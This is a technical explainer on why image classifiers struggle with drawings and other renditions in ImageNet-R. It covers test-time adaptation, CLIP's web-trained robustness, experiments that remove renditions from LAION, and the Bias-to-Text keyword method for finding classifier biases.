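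The two transformers have nearly the same design, but one starts at 43.1% and the other at 59.5%, so they must differ in their weights or in how the researchers prepared the images. The stronger one's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 suggests that it was trained on more than ImageNet-1K, perhaps on ImageNet-21K, although Zhang and colleagues say only that it was trained on the original ImageNet. If it was trained on ImageNet-21K, that dataset may help transformers more than it helped ResNet-50. The biggest gain in the table, the 19.7 points that SAR² added to the weaker transformer, brought it only a little above the stronger one's starting point.

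Adaptation also takes time. On 50,000 corrupted photographs, the transformer needed 93 seconds without adaptation, 210 with Tent, 511 with DeYO and 3,127 with CAZO. CAZO saves memory by testing many small random changes instead of calculating the best direction. *Tempora* (2026) finds that the ranking of methods on ImageNet-R changes with the time limit, so there may be no single best method for someone who needs answers quickly.

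Even CLIP, which has already learned from renditions, benefits a little from test-time adaptation. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 methods in one code base, using a CLIP model that scores 73.98% on ImageNet-R. The best method raised accuracy to 79.30%, but two lowered it, one to 71.66%. In *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026) reached at most 75.92% from almost the same starting point.

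Unlike augmentation, test-time adaptation adjusts the classifier during the test. By the end, the classifier has adapted to thousands of unlabelled renditions, so a good final score doesn't mean that it could have recognised the first few drawings. The test also consists entirely of renditions, which favours a method that adapts to the images it has just seen. The gain might be smaller on a mixed collection of photographs and drawings.

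### Images from a generator

Adding generated images to the training set, such as a thousand cartoons of flamingos from a text-to-image generator, would usually not test what a classifier can learn from photographs alone. Most of these generators were trained on captioned web images, which include cartoons, paintings and tattoos, so a classifier trained on their output would be learning indirectly from renditions. Any improvement would show the value of having renditions in the training data.

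Huang and colleagues' comparison includes one method that uses generated images, DiffTPT, but it uses them at test time and with CLIP. It builds on TPT, which makes altered views of each test image, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and adjusts the text prompt to lower the entropy of the combined prediction. DiffTPT adds views generated by a diffusion model. On ImageNet-R, TPT scored 76.52% and DiffTPT 76.33%, so the generated views brought no benefit over ordinary alterations such as crops. A classifier trained on photographs might gain more from them, since CLIP had already been trained on many renditions.

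A generator can also learn from the same photographs as the classifier. Seto and colleagues tested one such method, DDA, on corrupted photographs, where it raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy from 30.6% to 35.1%, compared with 37.8% for REALM. They did not test DDA on ImageNet-R, where the task would be harder. A model trained only on photographs may be able to remove noise from a picture of a flamingo, but it has had little chance to learn how people draw one.

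## Why do models trained on web images do so much better?

The first large improvement on ImageNet-R came from different training images. In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 that had first learned from about a billion Instagram pictures, with users' hashtags as labels, and then from ImageNet-1K. Its error on ImageNet-R was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet-1K alone. DeepAugment and AugMix, which only distort photographs, had reduced that network's error to 47.9%. (The text by Hendrycks and colleagues gives the improvement from Instagram as 37.5%, but the figures in their table differ by 33.3 points.)

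Instagram users post many drawings, tattoos and toys, and Hendrycks and colleagues had no reason to think these had been removed from the training set. This network may therefore have already trained on images like those in ImageNet-R. They couldn't settle the question without examining the training images, but they pointed out that pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has few renditions, had hardly helped. This comparison is only suggestive, because the Instagram set was also about 70 times larger than ImageNet-21K.

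Training on the Instagram pictures also raised the network's accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of hard photographs, from 10.2% to 45.4%. The pictures must therefore have helped not only by supplying renditions.

### From CLIP to the encoders of 2025

OpenAI's CLIP showed the same pattern in 2021. Its small version, ViT-B/32, scores 69.2% on ImageNet-R without any training on ImageNet's labels. On the full ImageNet test it scores 63.4%, worse than ResNet-50. The rough line fitted earlier to two standard models predicts 27% on ImageNet-R for a classifier with that accuracy on photographs, so this CLIP has an effective robustness of more than 40 points, compared with about 10 for ResNet-50 with the best combination of distortions.

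Later models of the same type score much higher. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 88.7% on ImageNet-R for a model whose image network has about 0.1 billion weights, and 95.2% for one with 0.3 billion. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of earlier models. ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-Sketch comes from Hermann and colleagues. The LAION model is an open copy of CLIP, trained on a public collection of captioned web images called LAION-400M.

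| Model | Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.28 million | 76.1 | 22.4 | 36.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 400 million | 63.4 | 42.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION | 413 million | 62.9 | 49.4 | 73.5 |
| Perception Encoder B | 5.4 billion | 78.4 | 66.1 | 88.7 |
| Perception Encoder L | 5.4 billion | 83.5 | 73.4 | 95.2 |

The larger Perception Encoder scores 95.2%, so it misclassifies only about 1,400 of the 30,000 images. Some of those probably have wrong labels or show a breed of dog that nobody could identify from a cartoon. The highest achievable accuracy is unknown, but ImageNet-R is no longer very useful for comparing the best image encoders. The larger Perception Encoder also scores well above the 84% estimated earlier for a person who gets only the dog breeds wrong, so it is probably more accurate on this test than most people.

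These models are still somewhat less accurate on drawings than on photographs. ImageNet-Sketch has the same 1,000 classes as the full ImageNet test, so the two scores are directly comparable. ResNet-50 scores 54 points lower on the sketches, and the larger Perception Encoder scores 10 points lower.

These scores date from April 2025, and newer encoders may well have scored higher since. Developers of chat models that accept images as well as text don't seem to publish results on ImageNet-R.

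### Captions or images?

CLIP differs from a photo-trained classifier in several ways, so we can't tell from its score alone which of them matters. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of training images, the training captions, the sentences that name the classes in the test, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to match images to their captions.

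To separate the effect of captions from that of images, Fang and colleagues needed pictures with both a caption and a class label. ImageNet could supply them, because many of its photographs came from Flickr. They found the original title, description and tags for 463,622 of the training photographs, and the text contained the class name for 94% of these. They then trained the same ResNet-50 image network in two ways, once on the captions with CLIP's method and once on the class labels.

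The captions brought little or no robustness. The best model trained on them scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 10.9% on ImageNet-R, while the rough line predicts 9.4% for a standard classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. The result is similar on the logit scale, which stretches differences near zero and so makes any robustness in a model this weak easier to see. On that scale, the caption-trained model is 0.16 above the line and OpenAI's small CLIP is 1.82 above it.

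To test whether half a million captions were too few to learn from, Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already been trained on 400 million captions. They trained only the image network from scratch. The model became more accurate, but its effective robustness did not improve.

They also tested whether images that make CLIP more robust would still help with most of the language removed. They used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned pictures from Flickr. The group first trained a vision transformer on the pictures alone, by having it match altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, which gave labels for 1.7 million of the pictures, and trained the network on these as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared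 with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two had similar effective robustness, and both had more than models trained on ImageNet.

The other possible causes did not account for the gain either. In earlier work, training on a random part of a dataset had lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the number of images alone doesn't explain it. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred ways of naming the classes for CLIP, some padded with random words. A few appeared to increase effective robustness, but only by making the model worse, as mixing in random guesses would. Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

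The remaining explanation is the kind of images used for training. Fang and colleagues call the web images more diverse, but they did not test which part of this diversity matters. A web collection has photographs of more scenes, from more places and angles, than ImageNet does, and it also has drawings. The YFCC result is harder to interpret because ImageNet-R's images also come mainly from Flickr, so some of them could be in the training set.

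### Removing the images most like the test

If web collections contain copies of ImageNet-R's pictures, a model may only need to remember them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) by deleting the training images that most resembled the test images and retraining CLIP.

Copies of test images in the training data were a plausible explanation for CLIP's better results. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP also did better on sketches that resembled something in its training data, correctly classifying up to 69% of those with a duplicate there but 35% of those with no similar image. This alone doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, since a sketch that appears all over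 the web may simply be clear and typical.

To decide what to delete, the group compared images by their vectors in an existing CLIP model. Call the similarity of two images s(t, x). It is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and it reflects both what an image shows and its style. For each test image t, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set:

m(t) = max s(t, x), over all ImageNet training images x

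They then deleted every LAION image z with s(t, z) greater than m(t) for at least one test image t. No remaining web image resembled a test image more closely than the closest ImageNet photograph did. The procedure removes far more than copies, because a cartoon of a flamingo usually resembles another cartoon of a flamingo more than any photograph does.

The original training set combined LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M without its internal duplicates, with the ImageNet training photographs, for a total of about 201 million images. Deleting the 5.7 million images that were too similar to ImageNet-R lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 72.9% to 69.5%. Deleting the 12.4 million that were too similar to any of six test sets lowered it to 67.9%. The rough line predicts about 31% for a standard classifier that does equally well on photographs, so CLIP kept more than nine-tenths of its advantage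 after the first deletion and almost as much after the second.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that CLIP's success was not mainly due to training images that closely resembled the test images. They acknowledged that their filtering left other kinds of renditions in the training data. Deleting sketches of dogs because the test contains similar ones still leaves all the sketches of cats, chairs and bicycles. CLIP could learn from these how a drawing represents an object, and combine that with what it learned about dogs from photographs.

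### Removing whole styles

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, much of the same group removed renditions from LAION-200M whether or not they resembled a test image. The dataset's 200 million images were too many to sort by hand, so the researchers used the two classifiers from their audit of ImageNet-R. They had trained these on 13,000 hand-labelled LAION-200M images and used another 6,000 to choose and test them.

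Both classifiers are built on a large CLIP model. The one for natural images assigns one of three labels: natural, rendition or ambiguous. The one for renditions estimates how much more typical an image is of renditions than of everything else. The group used the strict thresholds, which kept mistakes rare but made each classifier miss more than half of the images it was meant to find.

The result was two new training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The other 127 million images went into neither. Renditions make up 7.9% of LAION-200M at the strict thresholds and 13.9% at the classifiers' default thresholds, compared with 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet's training set.

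These counts also explain why the earlier deletions changed so little. The version of LAION-200M without images similar to any of the six test sets still contained at least 12 million renditions, more than three-quarters of the original number. The deletions removed the renditions most like those in the test, but CLIP still trained on most of the others.

The group then trained small CLIP models from scratch on four sets of 57 million images. The first was LAION-Natural. Two others were LAION-Natural with some images replaced by renditions, 13 million in one and 16 million in the other. The fourth was a random sample of LAION-200M. The table gives the average accuracy in percent on test sets from which the same classifiers had removed images of the wrong kind.

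| Training set | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million images replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Swapping 13 million renditions into the training data more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point. The networks, the training method and the number of images were the same in every case. All the training sets included captions, so captions can't explain the difference. This agrees with what Fang and colleagues found.

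The figures for renditions, including CLIP's 17.81%, are averages over seven test sets, not accuracies on ImageNet-R alone. The seven are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets from DomainNet (paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles). DomainNet's 345 classes are harder to choose among than ImageNet-R's 200, which partly explains why all the numbers are so low.

A CLIP model trained without renditions keeps its robustness to other shifts. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the three shifted sets of photographs in the comparison, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION images. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch it had much less, and came far closer to classifiers trained on ImageNet. Web photographs seem to be enough to make a model robust to unusual photographs, but much of its robustness to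 drawings seems to come from drawings in the training data. This would also explain why the Instagram pictures helped with both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

High scores on ImageNet-R therefore mean something different for web-trained models than for ResNet-50. If renditions are as common in Perception Encoder's 5.4 billion training images as in LAION-200M, the model was trained on more than 400 million of them. Its score of 95.2% shows that it recognises drawings and toys very well, but not how well it would recognise objects in a medium absent from its training data.

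### How many renditions to include

The researchers also combined the two clean sets in different proportions. They trained CLIP on these mixtures at several training set sizes and plotted accuracy on natural images against accuracy on renditions. They defined the best mixture as the point farthest from the origin, which gives the two kinds of image equal importance. The best mixtures had between one and three natural images per rendition, so renditions made up a quarter to a half of the training set. This range was the same at every size they tried, although the supply of 16 million renditions limited the larger mixtures.

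That is much higher than the 8% to 14% in LAION-200M. It is the right target only for someone who cares equally about photographs and renditions. A developer whose users upload almost only photographs would want fewer renditions, although including some does little harm.

In a second experiment, the group added renditions to a fixed number of natural images, so the training set grew. Accuracy on renditions rose quickly, and a small number of renditions raised it more than a much larger number of additional natural images did. Accuracy on natural images also rose slightly at first.

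For someone training a classifier from scratch, including drawings in the training set is easier than using the distortions and test-time methods of the previous section, if enough drawings are available. It doesn't help with a medium that the training set lacks, unless what the classifier learns from one medium carries over to another.

### Drawings in a style the model has not seen

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether it does. They trained small CLIP models mainly on captioned photographs and added images from DomainNet, varying the styles and objects included while keeping the number of training images about the same. They then tested each model on sketches of a fixed group of classes, with all of DomainNet's classes as possible answers.

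| Renditions in the training set | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of DomainNet classes outside the test | 19.2 |
| Sketches of objects that are not DomainNet classes | 27.1 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of DomainNet classes outside the test | 28.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of objects that are not DomainNet classes | 36.9 |
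| Four other styles, and sketches of all DomainNet classes | 44.3 |

Training the model on clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles, but no DomainNet sketches, raised its accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. That is about two-fifths of the gain from training on sketches of every class, so what a model learns from one medium transfers only partly to another.

In the table, adding sketches of some DomainNet classes to the training data made the model no better at sketches of the other classes, and slightly worse when the training data also included the four other styles. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If every training sketch shows one of, say, 100 objects, the model can learn that a sketch always shows one of those 100, and it will then choose among them when it sees a sketch of something else. To check this, they instead added sketches of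 objects that were not among the possible answers, so the shortcut could no longer produce a wrong answer. Accuracy rose to 27.1% without the other styles and to 36.9% with them.

The 36.9% is especially relevant to the 2023 deletion experiment, in which CLIP also lost drawings similar to the test images but kept many other drawings. In Kempf and colleagues' experiment, a similar training set recovered 70% of the gain that sketches of the tested objects would bring. They suggest that CLIP did so well after the deletions because it could combine drawings of other objects with photographs of the tested objects. If so, the 2023 and 2024 results don't conflict, because removing drawings of one object does limited damage as long as drawings of other objects remain, while removing all drawings does a great deal of damage.

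Doodles were an exception. A model trained on doodles of some classes, along with all the other styles, correctly named 50.7% of new doodles of those classes but only 1.7% of doodles of other classes. Half of the DomainNet captions named the style, and Kempf and colleagues wondered if this had led the model to treat doodles as a category of their own. When they removed the style from all the captions, the doodles' final vectors moved closer to those of other pictures of the same object, but accuracy on doodles of the other classes fell to 0.7%.

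The cause seems to lie earlier in the network. For each class and style, the group identified the internal values that most influenced the model's answer, then compared them across styles. Doodles had fewer of these values in common with the other styles than those styles had with each other. The model had apparently learned a separate way of recognising doodles that worked only for objects it had seen drawn as doodles. Singer and colleagues found something similar in VGG-16, whose later layers encoded drawings differently from photographs.

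Kempf and colleagues disagree with Fang and colleagues about captions. When they trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of styles, more diversity helped these too, but CLIP was consistently more robust. They attribute the difference to the richer information in captions, citing other work. Captions may help a model make better use of the renditions in its training data, even though they can't replace them. But the classifier that Fang and colleagues trained on YFCC-15M did about as well as CLIP, so the evidence on captions is mixed.

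### How far the style-removal result extends

All the CLIP models in the style-removal experiments were small, and none trained on more than 57 million images. Perception Encoder trained on almost a hundred times as many. On most rendition test sets, the models trained on LAION-Natural kept about 40% of the accuracy of equally large models trained on random LAION images, whether they had 16 million images or 57 million. The results therefore give no sign that training on more photographs improves transfer to renditions. But this is less than a fourfold range, and the researchers did not vary the size of the network, so a model trained on billions of photographs and no drawings might still transfer more of what it learned.

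Because of the strict filter, LAION-Natural lacks ambiguous images as well as renditions. The random sample has many of both, so comparing these two sets can't separate the effect of renditions from that of ambiguous images. The researchers expect images with both natural and stylised elements, such as a photograph of an arm with a tattoo, to be particularly useful for learning about renditions. The results are consistent with this, since the model trained on the random sample, which contained only about 4.5 to 8 million renditions, did nearly as well as the one that had 13 million. The comparison between LAION-Natural and the mixtures avoids the problem, because the researchers made the mixtures only from images that had passed one of the two strict filters.

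The same rendition classifier selected both the training renditions and the cleaned test images. It tends to select pictures that are obviously drawings, so the training renditions may match the test ones unusually well, which would exaggerate their benefit. But swapping in 13 million renditions also helped on the original, uncleaned test sets, where average accuracy rose from 21.98% to 40.48%. That is a gain of 18.5 points, compared with 23 on the cleaned sets. Part of the difference must come from the natural images in the original sets, which a model trained on LAION-Natural can already recognise easily.

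The group did not control which objects appear in the two training sets. If people draw flamingos more often than they photograph them, a model trained on LAION-Rendition would also learn more about flamingos. This could explain a few points of accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain why accuracy on renditions doubled while accuracy on natural images hardly changed.

The texture rule also limits the result, because it can put photographs of toys and other man-made objects in either category or leave them out. The result is therefore most reliable for drawings, cartoons and similar flat media, and less so for the toys, embroidery and sculptures in ImageNet-R.

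### What photographs do teach about drawings

A model may still learn something about drawings from photographs. The CLIP model trained on LAION-Natural got 17.81% of the cleaned renditions right, while guessing would have got less than 1%. Some of that accuracy could come from renditions the filter missed. In the test of the natural-image classifier, 5% of the images it accepted were not natural. Natural images are more common in LAION-200M than they were in that test, so the share of other images in LAION-Natural should be lower, perhaps 2%, or about a million images. Many of these would be ambiguous cases rather than plain drawings, but the mixing experiments suggest that even a small number of renditions can help.

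ImageNet provides better evidence because its renditions are rare enough to remove easily. The group used its natural-image classifier, at a less strict threshold, to select about a million of the training photographs. It then trained ResNet-50s on these and on random samples of ImageNet of the same size. Both sets of networks did about equally well on every test set, including ImageNet-R. An ordinary ResNet-50's 36.1% accuracy on ImageNet-R must therefore come almost entirely from photographs, not from the few renditions in ImageNet, such as its drawings of triceratops. The gains from Noise2Net, which distorts photographs with an untrained network, are further evidence that networks can learn to recognize renditions from photographs.

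In the mixing experiments, models that started with more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. A model that can already recognize many objects in photographs seems to need drawings mainly to learn how the medium represents them. This fits the finding that training on drawings of one object helps a model recognize drawings of another.

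## How are words such as "illustration" and "vector art" drawn from the errors?

The experiments described so far mostly began with a researcher's hypothesis, such as texture bias or a lack of drawings in the training data. Bias-to-Text (B2T) begins with the errors instead. It puts the images that a classifier gets wrong into words and looks for phrases that keep recurring. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias-to-Text*, presented the method, and a revised version followed at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2024 under the title *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*. (The study of cue conflict by Kim, Lee and colleagues is a separate work.)

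Kim and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether a celebrity has blond hair. It recognised 86.0% of the blond people in its test photographs, but only 38.2% of those whose automatic captions contained the word "man". Most of the blond people in the training photographs were women, so the classifier had apparently learned to use signs of gender as well as hair colour. They call an attribute such as gender a bias, and a word for it, such as "man", a bias keyword.

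### From errors to captions

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled images and separate the ones it gets right from the ones it gets wrong.
2. Caption every misclassified image with ClipCap, an automatic captioning model.
3. Extract up to 20 phrases of at most three words from these captions with an algorithm named YAKE.
4. Use CLIP to measure whether each phrase fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones.

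B2T uses only the classifier's predictions, so it works with any image classifier. It also takes little compute. On one graphics card, captioning 19,867 celebrity photographs took about 30 minutes, and extracting and scoring the keywords took less than 40 seconds.

ClipCap captions pictures by combining two existing models, CLIP and a language model. CLIP's image network turns the picture into a vector, and a small added network converts this into a series of vectors that serve as the beginning of a text. The language model then continues the text one word at a time to produce the caption.

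The wording of the captions depends on ClipCap's training data. Kim and colleagues used a version trained on Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with the text that websites attach to them. Its creators replaced many specific names with general terms, so that an actor's name became "actor". This probably explains some odd keywords in B2T's results, such as "biological species" for photographs of birds.

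### How YAKE chooses phrases

Ricardo Campos and colleagues designed YAKE to find the keywords of a single document, such as a news article, without any training or any other text for comparison. It gives each word w a score, and a lower score means a better keyword:

S(w) = R · P / (C + F/R + D/R)

F is the frequency of w compared with that of other words, D is the share of sentences that contain w, and C is higher for words that often have a capital letter. P is higher for words that tend to come late in the text. R measures how many different words appear next to w. It is high for "the", which can appear next to almost any word, and low for a word such as "vector" if "illustration" usually follows it. A good keyword is therefore frequent but appears next to few different words.

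A phrase gets its score from its words and from n, the number of times the whole phrase occurs:

S(phrase) = Πₖ S(wₖ) / (n · (1 + Σₖ S(wₖ)))

Suppose "vector", "illustration", "blue" and "flower" each have a score of 0.1. If "vector illustration" occurs 50 times, its score is 0.01 / (50 × 1.2), or about 0.00017. If "blue flower" occurs 5 times, its score is ten times higher, so it ranks lower, because lower scores are better. YAKE drops phrases that begin or end with a word such as "of" or "by", but allows one in the middle, so "step by step" can be a keyword. It also drops a phrase spelled almost the same as a higher-ranked one. With Kim and colleagues' setting, "illustration" and "vector illustration" are different enough for both to stay.

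Unlike the sentences of a news article, the captions are in no meaningful order. This does little harm, because common words appear throughout the captions, so their typical position is near the middle and P is about the same for all of them. The frequency of words and phrases matters much more.

The bigger problem is that YAKE processes only the captions of misclassified images, so a word can be common there just because it is common in captions generally. ImageNet's classes include so many dog breeds that "dog" will appear in many captions even if the classifier has no special difficulty with dogs.

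### The keyword score

B2T deals with this by comparing the misclassified images with the correctly classified ones. Let W be the set of misclassified images, C the set of correctly classified ones, and cos(x, a) the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vector for image x and its vector for phrase a. The keyword score, which Kim and colleagues call the CLIP score, is

score(a) = (1/|W|) Σ cos(x, a) over x in W − (1/|C|) Σ cos(x, a) over x in C

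A positive score means the phrase fits the errors better than it fits the correct answers. The similarities in this example are invented.

| Image | Classifier's answer | Similarity to "illustration" | Similarity to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of a dog | Wrong | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Drawing of a lighthouse | Wrong | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Photograph of a dog | Right | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Photograph of a lighthouse | Right | 0.20 | 0.16 |

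For "illustration", the average is 0.24 over the wrong answers and 0.21 over the right ones, so the score is 0.03. For "dog", both averages are 0.215, so the score is zero. YAKE might have extracted both words, but only "illustration" passes the check.

Kim and colleagues must have multiplied the similarities by a factor that their formula leaves out. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the difference between two averages can't exceed 2, yet they report scores of 2.02 for "hand drawn illustration" and 3.41 for "ocean" in another dataset. The factor is probably 100, which programmers commonly use with CLIP. A reported score of 2.02 would then mean a difference of about 0.02 between the average cosines.

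The score averages over all the errors, including those whose captions don't contain the phrase, so it also depends on how common the attribute is. Suppose tattoos make up 6% of the misclassified images and 1% of the correctly classified ones, and the word "tattoo" has a similarity of 0.30 to images of tattoos and 0.20 to all other images. The two averages then differ by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5 on the printed scale. A style that the classifier almost always gets wrong can therefore score low if it is rare.

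Kim and colleagues also report a keyword's subgroup accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on images whose captions contain the keyword, however many there are. In the blond-hair example, "player" scored 0.42, compared with 1.22 for "man", but its subgroup accuracy of 27.8% was even lower than that of "man".

### A test with a known answer

Waterbirds is a dataset built to mislead classifiers in a known way. It combines photographs of birds with separate photographs of places, so that most waterbirds in the training set appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier trained on these images learns to rely on the background. Kim and colleagues applied B2T to a ResNet-50 that correctly classified 75.6% of the waterbirds and 89.9% of the landbirds in a set of 1,199 validation images.

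The highest-scoring keywords were words for the backgrounds. For misclassified waterbirds, they were "forest" (2.12), "woods" (1.94), "tree" (1.45) and "branch" (1.20). Scores then dropped to 0.20 for "prey", and "biological species" scored −0.11 even though it was frequent in the captions. For misclassified landbirds, they were "ocean" (3.41), "beach" (2.83) and "surfer" (2.73).

On this dataset, the keyword score and performance on the matching subgroup have a correlation of −0.95, so words with a high score almost always mark images on which the classifier does badly. This strongly supports using the score as a filter. But both measures depend on CLIP, which computes the score and supplies the image vectors from which ClipCap writes its captions. If CLIP encoded an image wrongly, both measures could be wrong in the same way.

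The relationship between a word's score and the classifier's accuracy is looser for the blond-hair classifier. "Actress" had the lowest score on the list, −1.28, which should mean that the classifier does well on the images it describes. Accuracy on that subgroup was 83.3%, slightly below the 86.0% for all blond people.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the keywords could identify the images with a misleading background. They gave CLIP the keywords and had it sort the Waterbirds training images by background. Of the images CLIP placed in the minority groups (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water), 66% belonged there, and CLIP found 88% of all the images in those groups. With the plain words "land" and "water" instead, the figures were 25% and 59%. Specific words such as "forest" and "surfer" evidently describe the photographs better than the dataset's own group names.

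A separate group, El Kayouhi, Asma and colleagues (2025), repeated much of this work in *Revisiting B2T*, using the published code and their own reimplementations. They confirmed that B2T can extract keywords from the captions of misclassified images, can tell whether a word represents a bias, and outperforms other methods of finding biases. They rejected the claim that B2T can find labelling errors in a dataset, because it failed to find relevant ones.

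### Other captioning models and other wordings

If the keywords depended heavily on ClipCap, they would reflect the captioning model more than the classifier. To test this, Kim and colleagues repeated the extraction with four other captioning models and checked for nine keywords: "man" for the blond-hair classifier, "bamboo", "forest", "woods" and "trees" for waterbirds, and "ocean", "beach", "surfer" and "boat" for landbirds.

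| Captioning model | Keywords found | Keywords missed |
|---|---|---|
| ClipCap | 7 | bamboo, trees |
| BLIP | 5 | trees, ocean, surfer, boat |
| OFA | 5 | man, woods, trees, surfer |
| CoCa | 7 | woods, surfer |
| BLIP-2 | 8 | surfer |

All five models produced "forest" and "beach", so any of them would have led a researcher to the background. Some differences between the models are only in wording. For example, ClipCap missed "trees" but found "tree". OFA missed "man", the most important keyword for the blond-hair classifier, so Kim and colleagues are not quite right to conclude that the models agree on the most serious biases. They suggest combining several captioning models, which would make such a gap less likely.

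The score could also depend on how the keyword is presented to CLIP. By default, B2T puts it into the sentence "a photo of a [word]". Kim and colleagues compared this with the bare word and with two sentences about birds. The score stayed between 1.81 and 2.28 for "forest" and between 1.70 and 2.05 for "woods", while "wild" and "prey" never scored above 0.45. The wording therefore did not change which keywords passed. However, all four words describe photographs. The default sentence suits renditions less well, because "a photo of a drawing" could mean either the drawing itself or a photograph that contains one.

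In principle, B2T could replace CLIP in this step with another model that measures how well an image matches a text. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* describes the step in these general terms.

### What the captions can miss

B2T's most serious weakness is that it can only find what the captioning model mentions, because CLIP can reject bad keywords but can't add missing ones. For one photograph of a dog and a cat, ClipCap's caption didn't mention both animals. Kim and colleagues propose captioning separate parts of an image, with the rest covered up, so that the captions mention more of what it shows.

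The method fails on images that are too different from ClipCap's training data. Given chest X-rays, ClipCap produced nonsense such as "broken nose", and it described satellite images in generic phrases such as "city from air". Kim and colleagues say that such fields need a specialised captioning model. They also warn that ClipCap and CLIP have biases of their own, and that a person should make the final judgement about every keyword.

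B2T also needs labelled test images, because without labels there is no way to know which answers are wrong. *Classifier-to-Bias* (2025), which presents a later method, names this as a limitation of B2T and several similar methods. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) says the images must also include exceptions to whatever pattern the classifier relies on. If every waterbird in the test set were on water, a classifier that relied only on the background would make no errors for B2T to describe.

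ImageNet-R meets both conditions, since its images are labeled and almost all of them are exceptions to the rule that objects appear in photographs. ClipCap should also caption cartoons better than X-rays, because the web images in its training data probably included many illustrations.

### The ten keywords for ImageNet-R

For ordinary ImageNet photographs, Kim and colleagues ran B2T on one class at a time, choosing classes on which the classifier did especially badly. They found, for instance, that ResNet-50 tended to misclassify toilet tissue as a paper towel when there was a cat in the picture. For ImageNet-R, they ran B2T on the classes together. They pooled a random 10% of the set, or 3,000 renditions, with an equal number of ordinary ImageNet images to imitate uncurated data, in which photographs and unusual images may be mixed.

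The classifier was a ResNet-50 with ordinary training on ImageNet-1K, and it chose among all 1,000 classes. It got 52.8% of the images right. Kim and colleagues give this as the accuracy on ImageNet-R, but it must be the accuracy on the pooled images, since ResNet-50 gets only 36.1% of ImageNet-R right even when it chooses among 200 classes. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images is 76.15%. If the photographs in the pool were typical, its accuracy x on the renditions follows from

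(76.15 + x) / 2 = 52.8

which gives x = 29.5%. That is a plausible result for a choice among 1,000 classes.

The classifier was 52.8% accurate, so it misclassified about 2,800 of the 6,000 images. YAKE extracted keywords from the captions of those images, and the table lists them. Accuracies marked "about" are rounded to the nearest ten points.

| Keyword | Keyword score | Subgroup accuracy (%) |
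|---|---|---|
| hand drawn illustration | 2.02 | 19.4 |
| drawing | 1.61 | about 30 |
| hand drawn | 1.42 | about 20 |
| vector illustration | 1.38 | about 30 |
| tattoo | 1.27 | 12.2 |
| white vector illustration | 1.22 | about 30 |
| illustration | 1.09 | about 20 |
| sketch | 1.02 | about 20 |
| step by step | 0.53 | about 30 |
| digital art | 0.31 | 23.2 |

(Kim and colleagues print the same keywords, scores and overall accuracy in a comparison of training methods, where they call the classifier a vision transformer. One of the two labels must be wrong. ResNet-50 is the likelier one, because their description of it specifies the exact weights they used.)

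Nine of the ten keywords name a medium or a style. The other, "step by step", probably comes from drawing tutorials, which show a picture at successive stages. The classifier did far worse on all ten subgroups than on the whole pool. It did worst on images with "tattoo" in the caption, where it was right about one time in eight.

The keywords' scores do not reliably match their subgroup accuracies. "Digital art" has by far the lowest score, but its accuracy is close to that of "hand drawn illustration", which has the highest score. One possible reason is that the pool contained little digital art, since rare styles get low scores. Kim and colleagues don't report the number of images for each keyword, so the precision of the accuracies is also hard to judge. If each keyword had 100 images, the 7-point difference between "tattoo" and "hand drawn illustration" could easily be chance, but the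 40-point gap between "tattoo" and the whole pool could not.

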